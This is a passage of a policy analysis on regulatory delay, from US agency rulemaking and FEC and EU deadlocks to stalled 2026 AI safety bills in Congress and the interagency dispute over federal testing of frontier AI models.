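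The biggest gap in Yackee and Yackee's data is the period before an agency publishes a proposal. They time rules from that point, so their data leave out years of preparation and any rule the agency never proposed because it expected to lose. They say they could not test whether agencies held rules back for this reason. Weingast and Moran saw the same difficulty in judging whether Congress controls an agency.

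Two other studies by the same pair reached broadly similar conclusions. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, examined all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, though the effect seemed to fade or reverse for proposals that had been pending a long time. One possible reason for the faster pace is that an agency expecting close scrutiny does more of its work before it publishes anything. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and again found that agencies were issuing plenty of rules, although this evidence came from the officials' own accounts.

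### Deadlines and White House review

Congress often tries to prevent delay by writing a deadline into the law. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) collected data on how often it does so and how agencies respond. Most deadlines fell on a handful of agencies and on the more important rules. Agencies generally acted modestly faster under a deadline. The true effect may be larger than the data suggest, because important rules tend to be slow anyway. It could also be smaller, if Congress sets deadlines mainly for rules it knows an agency has nearly finished.

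Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies working to a deadline more often used interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. Courts often excuse the missing steps when a statute sets the deadline. A legislature that wants both a fast rule and a careful public consultation may therefore get only the fast rule.

Agencies also often miss deadlines. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, note that in extreme cases an agency never issues the rule. Scott Atherley found that agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines between 1995 and 2014 and met fewer than half, according to *Study*, the R Street Institute's summary of his work. He blamed unrealistic dates and the lack of consequences for missing them. His full paper, the R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines*, also cites the advocacy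 group Public Citizen's review of 159 regulations with deadlines in 2011, which found that agencies had failed to complete 78 percent of the required actions on time. These counts don't distinguish delays caused by resistance from those caused by a shortage of staff.

People harmed by the delay can sue, but judges can usually only order the agency to act by a new deadline. They rarely tell it what its rule should contain. Automatic penalties for lateness are also possible, but Congress would have to write them into the statute.

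Sometimes the agency has finished its draft, but the White House is holding it for review. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, normally has at most 120 days for this. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) follows a set of food safety rules that spent about a year there. The Food and Drug Administration proposed them on January 4, 2013, a year after the date Congress had set, and without some of the testing and monitoring requirements in its earlier drafts. That April, a federal judge ordered the agency to propose new deadlines for the work it still had to do. The public record showed little about how the review had changed the rules' content and timing.

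It is hard to say how common this is. A Cato Institute article, *What Regulatory Ossification*, mentions a worker safety rule that spent three years under review, but warns against arguing from such anecdotes. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) reports that a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. It also explains that case studies can't settle the matter, since a rule may be stuck under review because the agency is divided or because nobody is sure what the policy should be.

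Curtis Copeland's 2013 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, found that White House reviews of agency rules averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Agency officials told Copeland that the White House had held back costly or controversial rules before the 2012 election. The formal review procedure did not change, which suggests that the delay came from how the White House chose to use it.

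### The Federal Election Commission

Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) after the Watergate scandal to enforce federal campaign finance law. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, adopt a rule or issue an advisory opinion. This prevents one party from using the commission against the other, but it also lets either party's three members block nearly any action.

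The effect of a 3–3 vote depends on the question. A tie on a new rule leaves the old one in place. When a campaign asks for advice, a tie leaves it without the legal protection that a favourable opinion would give. When the commission ties on a complaint, it usually dismisses it, which favours the accused.

Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, reported in 2017 that the commission had deadlocked on about 3 percent of its substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and on 30 percent in 2016. She was a party to the dispute and may have chosen years that favored her case. But the four-vote rule was the same in both years, so it can't by itself explain the increase. Commissioners from the two parties had probably moved further apart on what the law should forbid. The rule mattered because it turned their disagreement into inaction. Lee Goodman, a Republican commissioner, saw many of the ties as refusals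 to enforce. He told the New York Times in 2015 that Congress had set the commission up to gridlock and that it was working as intended.

Democratic commissioners later found a way to use ties themselves, without any change in the number of votes needed for a decision. The law lets a person whose complaint has gone unanswered ask a court to declare that the commission failed to act. If the commission ignores the court's order, that person can sue the alleged offender directly. Around 2021, some Democrats began voting against closing deadlocked cases and against defending the commission in court. The cases stayed open on paper, and in a few of them private groups won the right to sue.

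The commission also needs four members for a quorum. It lacked one for the first half of 2008 and for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020. It lost its quorum again in early May 2025, after resignations and President Trump's removal of the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, and by that October only two commissioners were left. Without a quorum, staff can still publish campaign finance reports, but nobody can open an investigation or adopt a rule. Any disagreement over filling the seats was outside the commission, because the president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them.

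In May 2023, Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to clarify that existing law covers deceptive AI-made campaign ads. The law bars candidates from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as speaking for an opponent. In June, the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to invite public comment. Public Citizen filed a revised petition in July, and in August the commission agreed unanimously to take comments on it.

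In May 2024, while that petition was pending, Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democratic chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed requiring political ads on television and radio to disclose any AI-generated content. Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chair, wrote to her in June that the plan would intrude on his agency's authority and cause confusion shortly before an election. Weintraub, then his vice-chair, wrote in support of the FCC. In July the FCC voted 3–2 along party lines to publish the proposal.

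The two agencies' powers overlapped only in part. The FCC could regulate broadcasters but not social media, where a fake video is likely to spread fastest. The FEC could regulate federal candidates online but had no authority over state races. Even if either agency had won completely, some ads would have remained unregulated. The letters and votes divided more by party than by agency, although the dispute was ostensibly about jurisdiction.

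In September 2024, less than seven weeks before the election, the FEC declined to write a new rule and instead issued an interpretation saying that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. This cleared up some of the confusion, but campaigns still did not have to label anything. The FCC did not finish its rule before Brendan Carr, a Republican who had voted against the proposal, became its chair in January 2025.

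The FCC had acted faster on another use of AI. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that faked President Biden's voice. Within three weeks, the FCC ruled that an existing law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. The agency already had clear authority over the calls, and the vote was unanimous.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

A company needs permission to sell a genetically modified crop in the EU. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision. A committee of officials from the member states then votes on the draft. Either approving or rejecting it requires a qualified majority, which is at least 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

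A vote can easily meet neither threshold, a result lawyers call "no opinion". If 12 of the 27 states vote for a crop, 8 vote against and 7 abstain, for example, neither side has the 15 states it needs. The draft then goes to an appeal committee of more senior representatives, who vote under the same thresholds. If they also meet neither, the Commission may adopt the decision alone. For modified food and feed, it has generally considered itself bound to do so because the law entitles applicants to an answer.

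Lawmakers intended the last step of this procedure for exceptional cases, but it became routine for these crops. The Commission acknowledged in 2015 that it had been authorising modified food and feed without the support of a qualified majority of states ever since the current law took effect in 2004. In 2015 and 2016, by its own count, it had to adopt 17 decisions on sensitive products, mostly modified crops and the weedkiller glyphosate, after the states failed to reach a majority.

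Governments had reasons to abstain. A state that abstains can get the imported animal feed its farmers depend on and still tell voters that it never approved the crop. Germany often abstains in EU votes when its coalition parties disagree, so a split between veto players in Berlin can contribute to deadlock in Brussels. In November 2017 the German agriculture minister voted to renew the licence for glyphosate over the objections of the environment minister, who belonged to another party. The proposal passed with Germany's population counted on the yes side.

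The Commission didn't always use its power to decide. In 2001 the seed company Pioneer applied to grow an insect-resistant maize known as 1507. An EU court ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. In February 2014, under an older version of the procedure, 19 of the then 28 states opposed the crop in the Council, where governments' ministers meet, but this was too few to reject it under the voting weights of the time. The decision then passed to the Commission, which did not authorise the maize. Votes in 2017 also produced no majority either way, and again no permit followed. The Commission's power to decide broke the deadlock over imported feed, which it was willing to approve, but not over planting, where it was reluctant to overrule so many governments.

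The EU tried to reduce the conflict by changing what the states had to agree on. A 2015 directive let each state ban the growing of an approved crop on its territory, and more than half soon did so in all or part of theirs. The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for food and feed, but Parliament rejected it that October by 577 votes to 75, partly because members doubted that national bans on imports could work in a single market.

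In February 2017 the Commission proposed to change the procedure. Abstentions in the appeal committee would no longer count, so in the example above 12 states out of 20 would be enough, provided they had 65 percent of the population of the states that voted. The Commission also wanted to publish how each state had voted, to send deadlocked cases to ministers for another attempt and to be able to ask the Council for a non-binding opinion. Parliament adopted its position in December 2020. The reform also needed the consent of the Council, which represents the same governments that benefited from not having to choose. By December 2024 the Council had still not agreed on a position, so the old thresholds stayed.

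### What carries over to AI

The EU AI Act uses the same committee procedure. The Commission must go through a committee of member states to make a code of practice for general-purpose models valid across the Union, or to write common technical specifications where standards are missing, as many still are. States could split over a politically sensitive requirement for AI models as they did over maize.

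The Commission would face different pressure over AI models, though. Modified crops are banned by default, so a company like Pioneer has a strong reason to go to court to force a decision. AI models are usually allowed by default, so a developer gains nothing by hurrying officials. The people who would benefit from a decision are mostly members of the public, who may not know that it is late.

Judging by how long earlier rules took, a new US agency would probably miss the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines even if nobody tried to block its rules. After 1975 the Interior Department, which had long-established staff and procedures, finished only about 40 percent of its successful rules within 200 days of proposing them, not counting the time spent drafting. Gersen and O'Connell describe a faster route, in which a rule takes effect before the agency has considered comments, but this would be hard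 to reconcile with the bill's requirement to follow the ordinary process.

The bill avoids one of the FEC's problems, 3–3 ties, by putting a single Under Secretary in charge. But one reluctant appointee could then block action, which takes three commissioners at the FEC, and a president who disliked the rules would have only one official to persuade or replace. White House review would still apply, and the food safety rules show that a testing requirement can disappear at that stage after Congress has passed the law and the agency has done its work.

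The averages themselves should not be applied to AI regulators. Interior made thousands of decisions on subjects such as hunting and grazing, where problems usually change little from year to year. An AI regulator would make a few large rules about a handful of companies, and each would probably resemble the ergonomics standards more than a typical wildlife rule. In the Interior data, a rule that took two years also counts as a success if it was eventually issued, but an AI testing rule that took that long could arrive after the models it described had gone out of use.

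## How AI safety bills stalled in Congress

Congress has not passed a law telling any agency to write AI safety rules, so slow rulemaking has not yet delayed them in the United States. Congress made its most serious attempts in 2026, when two House members drafted a bipartisan package and a small group of senators negotiated a separate bill. Neither effort had produced a law by early December. One explanation is that too many committees could claim jurisdiction over the subject. Another is that the Speaker of the House and the president didn't want a law, in which case the committees hardly mattered.

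### One draft, up to eight committees

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The first title of the 269-page draft set safety rules for frontier models, and other parts covered research funding, cybersecurity, classroom curriculum, teacher training and workforce programs. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

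The Speaker refers each new bill to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. If the bill covers several subjects, the Speaker can name one main committee, send the relevant parts to others, and set deadlines for those other committees. Without a deadline, each of these committees can also block the bill unless the House leadership bypasses that committee.

A long package can also be delayed by disputes that have little to do with its main purpose. The draft would have extended a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. A long-term renewal of that law was already stalled, partly because of political objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, according to a Roll Call story on ArcaMax. If the package had stayed whole, the safety rules might have had to wait until the renewal dispute was settled.

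Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills, each meant for the committee responsible for its subject. This reduced the number of committees that could stop any one bill, but it also meant that a popular research measure could no longer help the safety rules pass. Obernolte hoped to solve this problem by recombining the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December. Trahan also wanted to move quickly, telling reporters in June that she would not have started unless she believed "something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

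### Which bills cleared committee

It is unclear how much of the package got through committee. Saxena first writes that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July and that the safety bill was separate from them, but later writes that the 11 bills went to different committees and that the ones assigned to Science cleared. The second version seems more likely, since the draft was divided to give each committee its own part. If so, fewer than 11 bills cleared.

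The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turned the draft's safety title into a separate bill, had not cleared any committee by mid-September. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, the House referred the bill primarily to the Energy and Commerce Committee and left the Speaker to set a deadline for the Science Committee later. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow," was still hoping on September 17 for a hearing in November.

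Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, reports that the Energy and Commerce chair, who has the most direct control over the bill, said in September that it would no longer advance. But Faisal does not quote the chair, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Obernolte's hopes for a hearing that same month.

Faisal also counts four frontier AI bills in the current two-year Congress and says all of them stalled in committee. Four bills are too few to show a pattern, and most bills on any subject die in committee. State legislatures pass a larger share of the bills they consider, but even they enacted only 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about one in nine, according to a trade group's count reported by Broadband Breakfast. It is therefore ordinary for a frontier AI bill to spend four months in a congressional committee.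 The stall needs a special explanation mainly because so many members of Congress called the subject urgent.

### The Senate talks

The Senate negotiations had to satisfy fewer people and committees. The participants were two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. Cruz's committee already oversees the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

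An aide and a lobbyist described the proposal to Reuters in mid-September. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model's release. The same part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable," which would determine how much the law required of developers (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

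The bipartisan AI safety talks were in trouble before public alarm about AI peaked in September. On September 11, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators differed over how far the bill should go. Over the next few days, several heads of AI companies called for slower development, AI-related stocks fell around the world, and members of Congress began looking for faster ways to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In the House, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026).

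Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch" under their own control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill in minutes, but any one senator can stop it by objecting. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Kennedy thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the November elections and probably after them too.

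By September 29 the main talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the two sides had not yet agreed on the bill and that any markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait for the lame-duck weeks between the election and the new Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said he was frustrated.

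Competition between committees doesn't explain this stall very well. The chair of the committee with the strongest claim was leading the talks, and the majority leader, who schedules floor votes, was taking part. If the senators meant what they said, they wanted a bill but could not agree on its terms, which looks more like gridlock than refusal. But a senator can easily claim to be frustrated without meaning it, and a few weeks of failed talks is a short time for Congress.

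### How preemption became a second dispute

Congress was fighting over whether to preempt state AI laws before it had a serious safety bill. In 2025 the Senate rejected, by 99 to 1, a moratorium on state AI laws that would have put no federal safety rules in their place. Republicans later dropped a block on state AI laws that Trump wanted in the annual defense bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a statute would be a much surer way to override them. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard."

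The Great American AI Act combined preemption of state laws with federal requirements for large AI developers. Developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes these duties as leading state laws raised to national standards. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, states would lose the power to regulate how developers build models. Trahan's office said the preemption would cover a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content. The federal rules would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

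That exchange turned some likely supporters into opponents. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it displaced so many state laws. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected tech companies to use the provision to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast.

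The sponsors narrowed the clause in July, and Trahan went further in an outline she released on November 19. The outline proposes "floor preemption," under which federal law sets a minimum and states may go beyond it.

| Version | State rules that would give way | State rules that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Rules on how developers build models, for three years unless renewed | Rules on how people use AI; general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws |
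| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protections for minors; state purchasing rules |
| Trahan's outline, November | Rules weaker than the federal ones | Rules more protective than the federal ones |

The July version won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, had worried about the June draft. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Purser praised the new version's narrower preemption and strong auditing rules.

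Floor preemption could be hard to apply. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state deadline of 24 hours would survive and one of 15 days would not. But if a state law had a shorter deadline and weaker audits, someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Trahan had not published the full text of her revision by the end of November, so the answer may still change.

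Reports conflict on whether Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, supports the revision. Faisal wrote on November 27 that Obernolte and Trahan had released it together. Broadband Breakfast credits the outline to Trahan alone, and Lau and colleagues cite Politico's reporting that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Politico's account is more convincing because it addresses his position directly. As of December 1, there was no good evidence that he supported the revision.

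The revision may also restore Senate confirmation, which the July bill removed. Faisal describes the new AI regulator as an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. If that is right, a future Senate could leave the office empty by refusing to confirm a nominee.

As formal models suggest, preemption could have made a deal easier by giving the White House and the industry a reason to accept safety duties. In practice, each change that pleased defenders of state law reduced what the White House and the industry stood to gain. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said that companies wanted one standard they could follow in all 50 states, not preemption "for its own sake." A federal floor would not give them that. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would make a common standard more acceptable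 to people who fear losing those protections.

The third panelist, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, told the audience that "three years is a lifetime in AI," but he was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July bill divided responsibility in a fairly similar way. Yet Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill, much of which the July bill would probably have blocked, so a politician can accept a federal role in principle and still object to the clause that would create it.

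### Proposals for a single AI committee

Several Democrats want to take AI away from competing committees, or at least coordinate the committees' work on it. Faisal reports that Senator Ruben Gallego filed a resolution in September to create a select committee, a special Senate committee that would deal only with AI and could subpoena executives. In November Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to the two candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen said he preferred a joint committee, with members from both chambers.

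Senators who chair committees, or expect to, were less enthusiastic about a select committee on AI. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the committee on health, education and labor, did not immediately support the proposal. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer over Van Hollen on December 1, and Schumer had not said where he stood.

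A new committee would remove veto points only if it took over the existing committees' power to send AI bills to the floor. Many select committees can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. If the existing committees kept their jurisdiction, a bill would still need to pass through them, and the new committee would mainly gather evidence and perhaps help their chairs agree on a text.

Committee leaders' resistance proves that they value their jurisdictions, but it is weaker evidence that jurisdiction stopped a bill. Faisal claims that "committee turf fights, not policy," are blocking the first American AI law, and cites a New York Times report on momentum for AI rules, the slow pace of legislating and turf battles. Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish summary of Times reporting with the same quotation from Van Hollen, mentions the momentum and the pace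 but not the turf battles. Faisal also lists disagreements over whether testing should be mandatory, whether federal law should override state law and whether Trump would sign. These are policy disputes, so the article's own evidence doesn't support its claim that policy isn't blocking the law.

### Whether leaders wanted a law

In mid-September Johnson said that AI companies could slow down on their own and did not "need the government to tell them" to. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development, arguing that the United States would lose its lead over China. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that Jeffries wanted Congress to act immediately. A moratorium would go much further than the FRONTIER Act's audits and incident reports, so Johnson had not rejected the bill itself. But he controlled the House schedule and showed no sign of wanting to make time for the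 bill.

President Trump took a similar position, saying on September 14 that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute tech companies. Reuters took this as a hint that he would not sign new rules. Later that month he and six chief executives signed a voluntary accord that relied largely on internal and external auditors. The accord left room for future regulation, but Trump encouraged "self-policing," according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

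Republican leaders did not all agree, however. Thune said in September that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race. Trump had shifted somewhat in June, when he signed an executive order that pointed toward more oversight of the most powerful models on national security grounds, as IAPP's *A view from DC* noted. His support for a bill may therefore depend on its contents, including how much state law it would override.

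By comparison, an energy bill passed both chambers within months. Senator Shelley Moore Capito and others introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in September 2026 to speed up federal permits for infrastructure. The nearly 500-page bill amends several major environmental laws. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to move it forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Two Oregon Democrats then held it up by refusing to agree to a time limit on debate, but the Senate passed it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1. Trump said he would sign it, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026).

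The same Congress, with the same filibuster and crowded calendar, passed a long and contested permitting bill in about three months. That bill had a willing president, a Speaker who let it reach the floor and enough senators from both parties. The FRONTIER Act was not assured of any of these. One successful bill can't show what would have happened to the AI bill with better sponsors or a different committee. Congress had also argued about permitting for years, so many members already knew what they would accept. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that congressional procedure alone made an AI law impossible in 2026.

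Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on AI chip exports to the year-end defense bill, even though there were several competing proposals. Attaching a measure to a bill that Congress expects to pass is a common way to bypass a slow committee, and party leaders can do this when they agree.

The election may also have given Democrats a reason to wait. Representative Greg Casar urged his party to hold out for a better permitting bill because Democrats would control both chambers in January. The same reasoning applies to AI. Trahan released her outline for floor preemption 16 days after the election, when Democrats no longer had to accept the best terms a Republican House would offer. No one has shown that this was her motive, and safety advocates had been asking for weaker preemption since June.

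The evidence suggests that the number of committees was a fairly small part of the problem. Dividing the package into separate bills resolved much of the committee problem, and the bills assigned to the Science Committee moved quickly. The safety bill remained stuck in a House whose Speaker preferred self-regulation, while senators who said they wanted a bill could not agree on one. Congressional rules still mattered because they let a single reluctant Speaker or president stall legislation for everyone.

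### What 2027 could reveal

When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. Jeffries is set to replace Johnson as Speaker, and Frank Pallone is the presumptive chair of Energy and Commerce. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, names AI as a priority but expects politics to make it trickier than quantum computing or fusion, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. Chip Roy, a Republican opponent of preemption, is leaving Congress. The committee system, the 60-vote threshold and the president's veto will remain unless changed.

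If the FRONTIER Act passes the House within a few months, the old Republican leadership was probably the main obstacle there. If Democratic chairs who all say they want a law still spend the year fighting over who should write it, committee disputes would look like a much stronger explanation. That fight could also test whether Jeffries is willing to set deadlines for them.

Democrats need four Republicans to end a Senate filibuster, and those Republicans might demand that federal law preempt stricter state laws. The House might refuse, which would deadlock the two chambers over state power even if they agreed on audits and incident reports.

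A bill that reached Trump would finally force him to sign or veto a specific proposal. Overriding a veto would be much harder than ending a filibuster. It would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Even a quick success would not prove that the new chairs and leaders caused it. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which could change the minds of returning members. Democrats may also find it harder to agree once their votes can produce a law. The 107 who wrote to Johnson in September were asking a Republican Speaker for a vote on safeguards in general. In 2027 they will have to agree on a specific bill and decide how much state law to give up to get it signed.

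## How federal agencies competed to test frontier models

While Congress argued over a safety bill, the Trump administration had to decide which of its own agencies should test frontier models. This should have been easier than passing a law, because the agencies answer to the president and none can veto his choice. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that put three agencies in charge but left out CAISI, which was already testing models.

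### The May agreements

CAISI signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The new agreements allowed the government to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. All five companies took part voluntarily.

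Within days the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. The removal is public record, but the explanations for it come from unnamed sources. CNN's Hadas Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, reports that the White House asked for the removal and told CAISI that the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI staff were given no reason for the instruction. Both accounts may be right if only senior managers heard the reason.

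The Next Web describes three camps inside the administration. The Commerce Department wanted testing to stay under civilian control. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to examine models before release, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The third camp, made up of pro-industry aides, thought any regulation would slow American companies. Anthropic had made the dispute urgent in April by announcing Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own.

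Commerce officials argued that if spy agencies ran the tests, companies would stop cooperating and other countries would see the testing as a weapon. The first objection is strong while testing is voluntary, but it would be much weaker if a law required developers to submit their models.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but cancelled at the last minute, saying it could weaken America's lead in AI. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his job as White House AI czar in March, helped persuade Trump to wait, according to media reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). He dropped his opposition when the review period fell to 30 days. The Next Web reports that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate. If so, it is odd that the White House thought CAISI's agreements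 would conflict with the order, unless the plans for CAISI changed during drafting.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The section does not cover biological or chemical risks, or the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

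The Treasury, the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that contains CAISI, has only a consulting role.

| Task | Who is in charge | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified cyber tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, as consultants |
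| Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA and other Pentagon officials, as consultants |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same consultants as for the tests, and AI developers |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | Developers and the federal government together | No particular agency |

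Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. A developer that planned to give a model to several banks on September 1 could give the government access as early as August 2, or wait until August 25 and still meet the terms.

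The order imposes no duties on AI companies. Its section on frontier models instructs only agencies, and one clause rules out using that section to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance scheme. The order also instructs CISA to issue binding directives, but these apply to the computer systems of civilian federal agencies. It instructs the Attorney General to prioritize computer crimes involving AI, under criminal laws that already applied to everyone.

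Several secondary accounts get these details wrong. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the review voluntary but also says it works by "requiring developers to submit their systems." Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* counts the 30 days from public release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access* lists NIST instead of the Treasury among the agencies building the tests. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, says taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, since a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials. The order's text can't settle whether that is true.

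The order also doesn't specify what happens if the 30 days end before testing is finished. The Brennan Center observes that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, even if the testers had found a problem. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law also allowed release by default.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also points out that a major developer could decline to take part and that the order provides no new money. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum that told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with companies on securing AI, possibly through joint testing. Among the lead agencies, CISA had lost a third of its staff and had no Senate-confirmed director, and the Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise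 to lead such work.

The White House finalised the voluntary framework in early August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), so the agencies roughly met their deadline. But the White House had still not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Gold that AI companies were unsure which models the framework covered.

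### Why CAISI was easy to sideline

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June 9 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was reportedly one of those officials. CAISI could continue testing and share its results inside government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gold's sources add that the White House told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings.

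Asked about CAISI's role, a White House spokeswoman described a "whole-of-government effort" and neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. It is easier to verify that CAISI stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November, about five months after the supposed pause began.

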